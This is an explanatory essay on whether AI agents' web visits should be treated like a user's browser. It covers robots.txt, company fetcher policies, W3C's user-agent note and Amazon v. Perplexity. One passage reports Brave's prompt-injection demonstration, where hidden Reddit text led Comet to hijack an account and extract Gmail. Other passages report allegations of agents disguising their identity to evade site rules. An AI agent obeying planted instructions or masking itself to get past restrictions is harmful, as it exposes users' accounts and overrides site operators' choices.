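# Is an AI agent just a browser? How agents' web visits compare with human ones

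## How browsers, crawlers and AI agents fetch a web page

A web browser is a program that fetches pages from websites and displays them to the person using it. For most of the web's history, the other programs fetching pages were mainly search engine crawlers, which collect them in bulk. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now fetch pages too, often because a user has just asked a question or assigned a task. Developers of these assistants argue that the software is simply the user's browser in a new form, and that websites should treat its visits as the user's own. Critics reply that it bears little resemblance to a browser because there may be nobody seeing the advertisements, the user may never visit the site, and the site may be unable to tell whether it is serving a person.

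The argument borrows the technical term *user agent*, which means software that retrieves, presents or acts on web content on behalf of the person using it. The term is nearly as old as the web. Martijn Koster, who maintained *The Web Robots FAQ* in the mid-1990s, used it for programs that perform networking tasks for a user, such as the browsers Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer and the email program Eudora. Whether an AI assistant is also a user agent depends on what happens during its visits, which are most naturally compared with a person's.

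### One visit by a person

Suppose someone wants to know whether a dishwasher is quiet and clicks on a search result for a review. The browser looks up the numerical address of the computer that hosts the site, connects to it and requests the page. The request is a few lines of text that give the site several pieces of information.

A request for a web page comes from an IP address, the number to which the site must send its reply. A home user's address normally belongs to a consumer internet provider and reveals their rough location. An address in a data centre suggests that a program on a server sent the request, although some people also route their browsing through data centres.

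The request also contains a user-agent string, a line of text meant to identify the requesting software. Chrome's string gives the browser's name and version and the operating system. A programmer can make software send any text as its user-agent string, and nothing in the request proves that the string is accurate.

If the person has visited the site before, the browser sends that site's cookies with each new request. Cookies are short pieces of text that the site stored in the browser on an earlier visit. They keep people logged in and let a newspaper recognise a subscriber or count how many free articles a reader has opened this month.

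The site's server now returns the page's HTML, the text of the page with instructions for its layout. The HTML refers to images, fonts and scripts, and the browser requests each of them separately, so a single visit can produce dozens of requests. The browser then runs the scripts, which may build the menu, load the comments or report the visit to a service that counts readers. Some operators have used this step to filter out automated visitors. Fossil (2013), a project that makes software for managing source code, described pages whose links stayed blank until a script filled them in, because most automated visitors at the time did not run scripts. In August 2026 the project added a correction saying that most automated visitors now run scripts and have user-agent strings that look normal.

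Advertising usually also loads at this point. A script sends a request to an advertising company's server to fill an empty slot the publisher has left in the page, often after an automatic auction that lasts a fraction of a second. The browser downloads and displays the chosen advertisement, and more code reports the display, which is counted as one *ad impression*. The person then reads, scrolls and perhaps clicks another link, which starts the sequence again. The browser may keep a private copy of the page's files so that the person's next visit loads faster.

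Software can stop partway through this sequence. A program that only requests the HTML and extracts the text runs no scripts and loads no advertisements. Another might complete every step without displaying the result to anyone.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

A *crawler* visits pages systematically to build an index or a training set, without a user requesting each page. OpenAI uses a crawler called GPTBot to gather content that may be used to train its models, and publishes its user-agent string and IP addresses. A separate crawler, OAI-SearchBot, supports ChatGPT's search features. If a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search.

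A *user-triggered fetcher* runs on an AI company's servers and fetches pages in response to a user's request. OpenAI's is called ChatGPT-User, and Search Engine World, a trade site, still described it this way in a guide updated on 2 November 2026. Google also treats fetchers as a separate category among its own programs. It compares them to wget, a simple download tool, and says they typically make a single request on behalf of a user. The type predates chatbots, and Google also lists fetchers that collect news feeds, prepare link previews for chat messages and read web pages aloud on request.

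A *hosted browser agent* is an AI assistant that operates a full browser running on a company's servers. One current example is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's service for longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, including on sites where the user has signed in through it. It keeps its own cookies and sessions and does not use the tabs, history or saved passwords in the user's personal browser. It can keep working after the user closes the computer, but it pauses when it needs a sign-in or a confirmation. Site operators may find this traffic labelled as ChatGPT Agent, the name of an earlier product, because several security services still use that label, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

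A *local browser agent* operates a browser on the user's own computer, often inside the user's logged-in accounts. One example is Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions the extension needs, including one that lets Claude click, type and take screenshots and another that lets it run tasks at set times, such as checking a website every day. OpenAI offers a similar extension, which since October 2026 can fill in forms and send messages on sites where the user is already signed in, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reported. These visits are the hardest to distinguish from a person's. Edwards (2026), in *AI Agents, Scrapers, and Crawlers*, a guide from the bot-detection company HUMAN, explains that local agents inherit the session and network characteristics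 of the user's manual browsing.

| Visitor | Example | What starts the visit | IP address the site sees | Cookies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Chrome | A person opens the page | The person's | The person's |
| Crawler | GPTBot | The company's crawling schedule | The company's | No reader's |
| User-triggered fetcher | ChatGPT-User | A user's question | The company's | None from the user's browser |
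| Hosted browser agent | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | A task from a user | A remote server's | The hosted browser's own |
| Local browser agent | Claude in Chrome | A task from a user, immediate or scheduled | The user's | The user's |

You can't tell from a product's name which row applies. ChatGPT Work uses the cloud browser when a task seems to need it, without the user selecting it. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes two other routes, a browser inside the desktop app with its own cookies and an extension that works in the user's Chrome profile. The same person using the same assistant can therefore reach a site in quite different ways, so any comparison with a browser has to be made for each visit.

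### Robots.txt and the early definition of a robot

The main convention for giving instructions to automated visitors, robots.txt, dates from 1994. In 1993 and 1994, crawlers (then mostly called robots) caused trouble on servers where they were unwelcome. Some swamped a server with rapid requests or retrieved the same files repeatedly, and others triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) gives these incidents as the reason for a common rule. Martijn Koster wrote the first version, partly because crawlers were overwhelming his own site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). On 30 June 1994, most of the robot authors on a mailing list agreed to a revised text.

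The mechanism is a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of a site. A short one might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A robot fetches this file first and looks for its own name. Here the entry for GPTBot is a request to stay away from the entire site. The asterisk stands for every robot not named in the file, and those robots may visit anything outside the drafts folder. If the file does not exist, no rules apply.

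The file does not block robots by itself. The 1994 text describes the standard as "not enforced by anybody", and *A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996) leaves it "solely up to the visiting robot" to read the file and act on it.

Since the file addresses robots, its scope depends on what counts as a robot. In the FAQ, Koster defines a robot as a program that retrieves a document and then, recursively, the documents it refers to. A program that follows only some links, or spaces its requests out over a long time, still counts. The Web Robots Pages exclude ordinary browsers because a human operates them and they do not automatically retrieve linked documents, apart from the images in a page. Yet in advice to programmers, The Web Robots Pages described a robot as "a kind of WWW browser" and recommended giving it its own name, so that server maintainers could distinguish it from people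 using interactive browsers.

The robots.txt convention had no official status for 28 years, until the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9309 in 2022. In the standard, titled *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues address the rules to "automatic clients known as crawlers". A client is any program that requests something from a server. They mention a browser once, as an example of a client that displays pages. In the 1990s, a program counted as a robot if it followed links recursively, but they mention this only as an example of what search engines' crawlers do.

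That change loosens the old test without clearly replacing it. RFC 9309 states that "Crawlers are automated clients" but leaves open whether all automated clients are crawlers, though a site operator might read the sentence as covering all automated software. RFC 9309 has no provision for software that fetches a page because a user asked for it.

"Robots Exclusion Protocol" (RFC 9309) requests that crawlers honour the rules in robots.txt, but states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". An operator who wants to control access should use a real security measure, such as a password. Listing a private folder in robots.txt may even reveal that it exists, since anyone can read the file.

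Nearly every site has a robots.txt file, although the file is a weak control. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano found a file with at least one rule on 94% of about 12.9 million websites in July 2025, and rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the thousand most popular sites. Some hosting platforms appear to add these rules automatically, so not all of them reflect a decision by the site operator. A draft standard of 30 October 2026, summarised in specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, would also let operators use the file to object to AI training on their pages without asking any program to stay away. Microsoft has promised to honour such objections from 1 February 2027.

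### Why a page fetched on request fits neither category

In the dishwasher example, suppose the person instead asks ChatGPT whether the machine is quiet, and ChatGPT-User fetches the review. The fetcher is not a robot by Koster's definition, because it retrieves one document and follows no links from it. But it doesn't fit easily among the browsers Koster excluded either, because no human operated the program that requested the page. The user only asked a question, and may not know which pages the program has read until the answer appears.

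*Web Robots*, a chapter of an O'Reilly textbook on HTTP (the protocol for web requests), defines robots differently, as programs that automate a series of web transactions "without human interaction". One of its examples requests share prices every few minutes to draw a graph and follows no links. Under this definition, whether the fetcher is a robot depends on whether typing a question counts as interaction. The chapter also calls robots "self-animating user agents", so calling a program a user agent does not rule out its being a robot.

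Some evidence suggests that people trigger these fetches. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, a series from the network company Akamai, plotted the hourly traffic of several AI companies' programs by region. Requests from the ChatGPT and Perplexity fetchers generally fell during each region's night, while the companies' crawlers showed no daily rhythm. Traffic from Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, showed no daily rhythm either, which Lester took as a sign that users drive less of it. A dip at night is good evidence of what starts a fetch, but it does not show who chose the page.

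An agent's category also depends on its task. An assistant may consult several sources for one question, as Edwards describes, and if it follows links from one page to the next, it does on a small scale what the robots of 1994 did on a large one. Local browser agents are also hard to classify. Claude in Chrome works inside a normal browser, but during a scheduled task it can open pages with nobody at the keyboard. In the 1990s, programs operated by a human almost never retrieved pages automatically, so nobody had to decide which of Koster's two reasons mattered more. OpenAI and Google now generally treat robots.txt as not binding on requests that a user has triggered.

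### How a site earns from a visit

For many site operators the classification matters because visits pay for the site. Advertisers pay by the impression or click, which requires the page's code to run, and they get something for their money only if a person looks. Subscriptions depend on visits less directly. A reader opens a few free articles, meets a paywall, and sometimes signs up. Review sites like the one in the dishwasher example commonly use affiliate links, which carry a tag identifying the site, and the shop pays the site a commission if the reader follows the link and buys. A shop or hotel earns from the sale itself and may not mind whether a person or a program completes the order form, so an agent's visit that brings a newspaper no income may bring a shop a customer. Many sites, such as those of public bodies, earn nothing from any visitor and still pay for the server.

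### What a judge of the comparison has to settle

Someone deciding whether a particular agent's visit deserves a browser's treatment needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What exactly do developers claim when they call an agent the user's browser, and what treatment would follow from it?
2. Who makes the visit, and how far does the user direct it?
3. When software reads the page, do the advertisements load, and does anybody see them?
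4. Do people who have read a summary still open the source page?
5. What does the AI company keep from the page, and does it reuse the material for other users or for training?
6. Can the site tell the agent from a person, and what can its operator do about the visit?

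## The claim that a user's agent is a browser

Developers usually give their argument in a sentence or two. Put together in its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. A person who is free to read a public web page is also free to choose the software that fetches and presents it.
2. Software that fetches a page because a person has asked for something, and uses the page to serve that person, is working as the person's user agent. A browser does the same job.
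3. AI assistants differ from familiar browsers in several ways. They may skip the advertisements, run on a company's servers or return a summary in place of the page. But people have long used tools with one or another of these features, and their visits still counted as their own.
4. A website should treat a request from a person's user agent as a request from that person.
5. A website should therefore treat an AI assistant's visit on a user's behalf as the user's own.

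Defenders of the claim conclude from it that robots.txt does not apply to the visit, that the site must not treat the agent worse than it would treat Chrome, and that the user, rather than the developer, is responsible for the visit. People often treat these conclusions as one, but each needs its own extra premise.

A user's agent is exempt from robots.txt only if the file applies to crawlers alone. The standard gives some support for this, since it addresses its rules to crawlers. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports on an October 2026 video in which Google explained that the file covers crawling and does not govern how anyone uses the content afterwards. Whether fetching one page on request counts as crawling remains an open question. Exemption is also the most modest of the conclusions, because robots.txt doesn't block visits, and a site that loses this argument can still refuse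 the agent by other means.

The claim that a site may not single agents out is much stronger. People have no general right to be served. A newspaper turns readers away at its paywall, and a shop can close a customer's account. If a site treats the agent's visit as the user's own, the agent gets whatever the user would have got, which may be a login page. Developers object to a site that would have served the person and refuses only because of the software. To argue that a site may not do this, they need a premise about what websites owe to people who use unusual software, and the definition of a user agent does not contain one.

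The conclusion about responsibility relies on a comparison with browser makers, who are not normally held responsible for the pages their users open. The comparison fits the decision to visit a site better than it fits mistakes made during the visit. If an assistant orders the wrong dishwasher, or a fault makes it request the same page a thousand times, the user did not choose that outcome. A developer could accept responsibility for how its software behaves and still maintain that the user decided to visit the site.

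### Perplexity's defence of its assistant

Perplexity, whose AI assistant answers questions using pages it fetches from the web, published the best-known version of the argument in August 2025. It was responding to *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, in which Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, accused it of disguising its software to get around sites' restrictions. Perplexity responded a day later, according to Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot*.

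Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) mainly distinguishes between collecting pages systematically and fetching them on request. The company says its assistant visits a site only when someone asks a question that needs current information, such as what reviewers think of a new restaurant. The assistant then reads the page and writes an answer, without storing the content or training on it. Perplexity also cites Google's user-triggered fetchers as a precedent, because Google already lets a user's request take priority over robots.txt.

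The company then compares its assistant with quite different things. It warns that treating every automated tool as suspect "would criminalize email clients and web browsers". Later it compares the assistant with a human one, who looks things up when they don't know the answer.

An email client can check for messages every few minutes with nobody at the keyboard, and few people would call it a crawler. So automation alone doesn't make a program a crawler. But an email client collects messages that people have sent to its user, from an account the user holds, and does not choose whose material to read.

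A human assistant does make choices, and in that respect is the closest match to Perplexity's software. But an assistant who reads a dishwasher review for an employer is, unlike a browser, a second visitor to the site. They may see the advertisements, the site can refuse them, and they are responsible for what they do there, possibly along with the agency that sent them. The comparison shows that reading on someone else's behalf is ordinary, but not that the visit is the employer's own. If anything, it suggests that the developer shares responsibility.

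Perplexity's warning about criminalising browsers also overstates what Cloudflare had asked for. In the same post, Cloudflare described a test in which OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read the robots.txt file and stopped when the file disallowed it, which Cloudflare called the appropriate response. Cloudflare objected to software that hid its identity and disregarded a site's instructions, and a fetcher could serve users without doing either. Perplexity denied that most of the traffic in question was its own.

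Perplexity's stronger argument in the post is that if infrastructure companies approve some tools and block others, access to the web will depend on which software a person uses, and newer services will suffer most. A person researching a medical condition through a blocked assistant loses access to pages that anyone with Chrome can read. I expect even critics of Perplexity to take this argument seriously, since it does not depend on whether the company behaved well in 2025.

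### What the companies do about robots.txt

OpenAI once told site operators in its documentation that they could use robots.txt to manage all three of its main programs, including ChatGPT-User. The new text offered that control only for the training and search crawlers. For ChatGPT-User, OpenAI now writes that "robots.txt rules may not apply", because a user initiates the action. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the change to 9 December 2025. OpenAI may have made the edit slightly earlier, since Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025) reported it early that morning and credited a LinkedIn post by the consultant Pieter Serraris.

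PPC Land took this to mean that ChatGPT-User would ignore robots.txt. OpenAI said only that the rules "may" not apply, and its documentation does not explain when they still would. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named it, according to data from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access, reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. TollBit counts any such request as a bypass, whatever OpenAI's policy, so the figure measures how often OpenAI's behaviour conflicts with sites' rules and does not show that OpenAI broke a promise.

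Search Engine Journal reported that Perplexity's fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores robots.txt, and that Perplexity gives the same reason as OpenAI. Google applies the rule to all its user-triggered fetchers, which "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch. Search Engine Journal explains that Chrome doesn't check robots.txt when someone types in an address, and that Google likewise regards its agent as the user's proxy.

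That comparison fits some of Google's fetchers better than others. NotebookLM, a research tool, requests the individual addresses that users supply as sources, which is very close to typing an address into Chrome. AI agents on Google's servers, which visit sites under the name Google-Agent, navigate the web to carry out a user's request, and the user may not have named any page. Google puts both in the same category, so the category depends on who started the process, not on who chose the page.

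By contrast, Anthropic promises that Claude-User, its equivalent of ChatGPT-User, will follow robots.txt. It says that if a site disallows Claude-User, Claude will not retrieve the site's pages in response to a user's query. Willison (2025), a programmer who tried Claude's fetching feature when it was new, found that it appeared to obey robots.txt.

| Program | Policy on robots.txt | Reason the company gives |
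|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Rules "may not apply" | A user initiated the action |
| Perplexity-User (Perplexity) | Generally ignores the rules | A user asked for the page |
| User-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent (Google) | Generally ignore the rules | A user requested the fetch |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | Follows the rules | Site owners should have transparency and choice |

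Anthropic's promise covers only Claude-User and the company's two crawlers. A separate page covers Claude-Agent, the name used by browsers that Anthropic hosts for Claude. That page gives no robots.txt policy, according to *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents*, Search Engine Journal's list for November 2026. The gap matters because hosted browsers are becoming more independent. Claude Duet, an Anthropic product that runs on a cloud machine with its own browser, can check a user's accounts every few hours without waiting for an instruction, The Indian Express reported in *What is Claude Duet*.

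The disagreement among the companies weakens the argument that a user's request settles whether an agent may visit a site. Their fetchers do much the same work for much the same reason, yet Anthropic lets a site's instruction override the user's. In TollBit's data, 26% of North American sites disallowed Claude-User, and the same share disallowed Perplexity-User. Claude-User loses access to the sites that disallow it, while Perplexity's policy generally lets its fetcher in.

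By contrast, the companies largely agree on training. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have joined Microsoft in committing to the draft robots.txt signal against training, according to Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*. The signal does not cover pages that an assistant reads to answer a question.

### The W3C group's definition of a user agent

The claim gained some support in October 2026, when the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published *User Agents* (2026) as a Group Note. W3C publishes many of the web's standards, and the group advises on the web's overall design. A Group Note carries no endorsement from W3C or its members, so a developer can't accurately cite it as W3C's official position.

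The group defines a user agent as software that interacts with outside websites on its user's behalf. Besides browsers, the group also counts search engines, voice assistants and generative AI systems that summarise pages, help people navigate sites or perform automated actions. By this definition, ChatGPT and Claude are user agents when they read a page to answer someone's question.

Search engines complicate any argument that this definition exempts user agents from robots.txt. The group counts Google Search as a user agent, but Google says that Googlebot, the crawler that supplies it, always respects robots.txt during automatic crawls. If being a user agent were enough for an exemption, Googlebot would have one too.

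A defender of the claim can reply that a search engine has separate parts. One part answers the person's query, and another collected the pages days earlier for no particular user. The group accepts that an application can contain some parts that are user agents and others that are not. The reply seems right, but if the crawler and the results page need separate treatment, the label "user agent" no longer settles the matter, and one has to ask whether a user's request prompted this particular fetch. Developers can still argue that it did, but they would then be relying on the facts of the visit, as Google does when it divides its own programs into crawlers and fetchers.

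The group also gives user agents three duties towards their users, and AI assistants do not always fulfil them.

*Protection* means that visiting a page should be safe, and that sites should learn no more about the user than necessary. Browser makers have worked on this for decades, for example by isolating pages from the rest of the computer. Agents bring new risks because they can have access to passwords, email and financial accounts while reading text written by strangers. In one demonstration, the browser maker Brave hid instructions in a Reddit page and asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page. The attack took over the user's Perplexity account and extracted email from Gmail. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) adds that the teams modifying browsers to build these agents often lack experience in browser privacy, and that small decisions can have large unintended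 effects.

*Honesty* requires the software to explain what it is doing. If it transforms content or acts in ways the user can't easily observe, it should give them a meaningful view of its sources, actions and results. An assistant that merges five reviews into one paragraph without naming any of them does not meet this requirement. The duty is to the user, but publishers would also benefit because users can visit the sources it names.

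*Loyalty* means putting the user's interests ahead of those of the software's maker and everyone else. A company may charge for its user agent, but it may not obstruct people who want to switch to another. An assistant would breach this duty if it steered its user towards a shop because the shop paid its developer.

Software that fails in one of these duties can still be a user agent. The group says that a browser that lets unrelated sites track a person through a shared cookie is failing in its duty, but still calls it a browser. So a critic can't exclude an AI assistant from the category by pointing to a security flaw. But a developer who calls an assistant a user agent also accepts these duties, and it is fair to ask how well the assistant meets them.

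None of the duties binds websites. The group writes that a user agent serves its user and "not any of the other constituencies". That explains why an assistant might skip an advertisement, but it gives the publisher no reason to welcome the assistant. If anything, a site has reason to be wary of software designed to favor the user when the user's interests conflict with the site's.

The group's own history of video on the web includes such a conflict. Around 2012, copyright owners wanted copy protection before they would let people play their films in browsers. After negotiations among browser makers and other W3C members, browsers adopted Encrypted Media Extensions, a system under which the browser will not help a user copy the film they are watching. The group acknowledges that many people consider this a mistake. Still, it does not regard such a restriction as automatically disloyal, because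 users might otherwise not have received the films at all. The same reasoning could justify an assistant that honours robots.txt, provided the developer accepted the restriction for the users' benefit. So loyalty to the user does not clearly require Anthropic to drop its policy.

### Rescorla's argument for user control

Eric Rescorla, who used to work at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives a fuller reason for siding with the user. In *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), a post on the blog Educated Guesswork prompted by Amazon's lawsuit over the Comet browser, he argues that website owners have always wanted browsers to present pages exactly as designed, while users want to block the advertisements, translate the text or have it read aloud. He sides with the users, and thinks most people who build browsers do too.

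The argument depends on how web pages are delivered. A page arrives as text and instructions that the user's software interprets, so the user can enlarge the type, change the colours or remove the clutter, whereas a television channel or a phone app largely fixes what its audience gets. In a statement of principles that Rescorla quotes, he and his Mozilla colleagues wrote that people who use assistive technology "need not ask the site's permission". In exchange for giving up this control, a site can offer a rich service to anyone with a browser, without persuading them to install anything or submitting to an app store's rules.

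An agent extends this control from the appearance of a page to the way a person uses it. A shop normally decides which products appear first and which of them are paid placements. An agent can read the same results, ignore the sponsored ones and rank the rest by what the user wants. The shop does not have to build anything new, because the agent uses the site's existing links and forms. Rescorla sees agentic browsing as another browser feature of this kind, which people choose because they prefer it to the shop's own arrangement.

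Rescorla also argues that the person who chose the software, configured it and decided where to go should be responsible for what it does. If a site could hold a developer liable because a user's software broke the site's terms, he reasons, then a site whose terms forbade ad blocking could pursue any browser maker that included an ad blocker. Even Cloudflare, a critic of Perplexity, has accepted part of this view. In *The age of agents*, it described the hosted browsers of ChatGPT agent and several other services as used by their customers, and not necessarily by the companies running them.

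His evidence also supports Perplexity's worry about a web that favours approved software. Sites often disable features for browsers whose user-agent string they do not recognise, sometimes by mistake, and they did so long before AI assistants existed. Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers built on the same code as Chrome, therefore send Chrome's string much of the time. Chrome's own string still contains the names of older rivals for similar reasons.

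However, control over a page after it arrives is different from a right to receive it. Reader mode rearranges a page the site has already agreed to send, but an agent that is refused has no page to rearrange. Rescorla would answer that control means little if a site can withhold the page from anyone whose software gives them that control. This is a good reason to distrust refusals based only on the software's name, but it is less persuasive where the site can point to a cost. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from September the company would by default block agents from pages with advertisements on domains new to its service. Cloudflare reasoned that an advertisement signals that the owner meant a person to see the page.

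Rescorla's argument is about a browser on the user's computer, which sends the requests itself and may share the user's cookies and passwords. He considers an agent that shares all of these "basically the user", and one that shares none of them just another program on the web. He adds that a developer could use the browser to send requests that no user had asked for, and that most technologists would then say the developer was visiting the site. His case is therefore strongest for local browser agents. It would need further argument to cover a fetcher such as ChatGPT-User, whose requests come from OpenAI's servers and carry none of the user's cookies.

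### What earlier browsers and assistive tools show

The remaining support for the claim comes from comparisons with older software. When critics say a feature disqualifies an AI assistant as a browser, defenders point to an accepted tool that has the same feature.

Lynx, a browser from the early 1990s, displays pages as plain text. It shows no images and runs no scripts, so most modern advertisements never appear. Since Lynx is a browser, loading advertisements can't be essential to being one.

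A screen reader turns a page's text into speech or braille for people who can't see it. Its user never looks at the layout, and may skip from heading to heading without hearing most of the page. Sighted users can also bypass the layout with a reader mode, which strips a page down to its main text. Both tools count against the idea that somebody has to see a page as the designer intended.

Ad blockers go further, because they stop the browser from requesting advertisements. They are a weaker precedent than the others because many publishers have never accepted them. Some publishers detect them and withhold the page, and some have gone to court. A browser with an ad blocker is still a browser, but it doesn't follow that sites must accept it.

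Some browsers also fetch pages through a company's servers. With Opera Mini, a browser for mobile phones, Opera's servers retrieve and compress each page before sending it to the phone. In *You're Gonna Need A Bigger Browser*, Berjon notes that several browsers now include VPNs, which route a person's traffic through another company's computers. He argues that a user agent need not be confined to one device and could run partly in the cloud on its user's behalf. Google's fetcher for reading pages aloud is even more similar to an AI fetcher, and Google exempts it from robots.txt.

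Each example argues that a feature isn't enough to disqualify a program as a browser, because an accepted tool has the same feature. This is a sound answer to objections based on one feature, including several common ones. A critic who says only that "no human saw the ads" or "the request came from a data centre" has not shown that the visitor isn't a browser.

This argument doesn't settle whether a site should accept several departures from ordinary browsing at once, even if each is harmless alone. Each of these older tools differs from an ordinary browser in only one or two ways. The Lynx user still picks the page and reads it. A person with a screen reader usually runs it on top of a normal browser, which loads scripts and advertisements as it would for anyone else. Opera Mini's servers send the page to the person who asked for it. But when ChatGPT-User fetches a dishwasher review, it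 may load no advertisements, work from a company's servers, choose the source itself and give the user a few sentences drawn from several sites.

People who need the assistant in order to read are an exception. A blind person might ask an AI to describe a page that their screen reader can't handle, and the AI then does what assistive tools have always done. A site that blocks it may shut that person out. But the same fetcher also serves people who could have opened the page themselves, and the site usually can't tell which kind of user sent it.

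The amount of traffic also matters. Few people browse with Lynx, so a publisher loses little by serving them without advertising income. AI fetchers, however, already generate substantial traffic on some sites. Search Engine Journal's November list gives about 11,100 requests a day from ChatGPT-User, against 790 from GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. These figures come from one site, whose readers probably use AI more than most, but they show that an exemption for user-triggered fetches can cover far more traffic than the crawler rules do.

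Developers can fairly reply that a thousand people asking a question are a thousand users, and that a browser is still a browser when it becomes popular. But popularity affects how sites should treat agents, because a site that can afford to serve a few visitors who bring it nothing may not survive if most of its visitors are like that.

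## Who makes the visit and who directs it

When developers say that the user is the one visiting a site, they may mean that the user's computer sent the request, that the request used the user's account, or that the user gave the instruction behind it. With an ordinary browser, all three are usually true, so developers don't have to specify which they mean. With an AI assistant, one can be true without the others, depending on how the company built it.

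### One request through three kinds of agent

Suppose someone asks an assistant to find the cheapest 12-pack of batteries at an online shop where they have an account.

If the assistant uses a user-triggered fetcher, the user's computer never contacts the shop. The computer sends the question to the AI company, where a model picks one or more pages to read. The fetcher requests those pages using the company's IP address and without the user's cookies, so the shop returns what it shows visitors who aren't logged in, without members' prices. The AI company receives the question and the text of every page fetched, and the user receives an answer. The shop does not learn who asked or whether multiple requests came from the same person.

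With a hosted browser agent, the AI company opens a full browser on a server. The browser loads the shop's home page, and the model examines the page, chooses a step such as typing "12-pack" into the search box, and examines the result. The shop receives a continuous session from the server rather than from the user's computer. If the user has signed in through the hosted browser, the shop also receives cookies for the user's account and can show the user's own prices and delivery dates. The AI company receives every page that the browser displays, and the cookies that keep the user signed in are stored on the server.

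With a local browser agent, only the browser on the user's own computer contacts the shop. The browser requests the page using the user's IP address and cookies. The assistant sends the user's instruction and a screenshot, or some other description of the page, to the AI company. The model replies with a step, such as clicking on the third result, and the browser carries it out by sending the shop another request. This repeats until the assistant has found the batteries. The shop receives roughly what it would have received if the user had clicked. The AI company receives pictures of the pages, including a home address or past order if one is on the screen, but its servers never contact the shop's.

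### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US federal appeals court ruling on AI agents and anti-hacking law, issued in August 2026, relied on that separation between the two companies' servers.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's account of the dispute. Perplexity went ahead, and declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon see when the Assistant was active. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet did not offer shoppers the option of adding products to existing deliveries, and that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories.

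Amazon sued four days later in a federal court in California, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's equivalent. The CFAA is a 1980s law against hacking that carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the main accusation was that Comet entered customers' private accounts and bought things there while posing as Google Chrome.

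On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", Search Engine Land reported. The order barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of the store and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected. It never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, paused it before it could start on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 30 March the court paused it for the rest of the appeal, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

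A three-judge panel threw out the injunction on 4 August. To win under the CFAA, Amazon would have to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The panel based its decision on whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer and did not rule on the other requirements.

The panel first considered whether Perplexity's servers communicate with Amazon's. According to WSGR, another law firm, the panel described a system in which the user's browser fetches the page, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, and Perplexity sends back instructions for navigating the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. This matches the local browser agent in the battery example.

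The panel then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers indirectly. The Supreme Court had interpreted "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. In the panel's view, Perplexity did not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions; the user had entered, "with the help of the Assistant". The panel also found that the Assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the statute concerns access by a person and the panel considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced.

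Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, the panel resolved any ambiguity against liability. It worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. California's law defines access more broadly and covers causing input to a computer, but the provision Amazon used still applies only to a person who causes unauthorised access (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The California claim failed for the same reason as the CFAA claim.

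Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered a person's social networks on one page, and with its users' consent it sent promotional messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The court held that Power needed Facebook's consent as well as its users'. The August panel left that rule in place but found that it did not settle the new question, because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and spent most of its analysis on whether Power was authorised to do so. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the facts also differed, since Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

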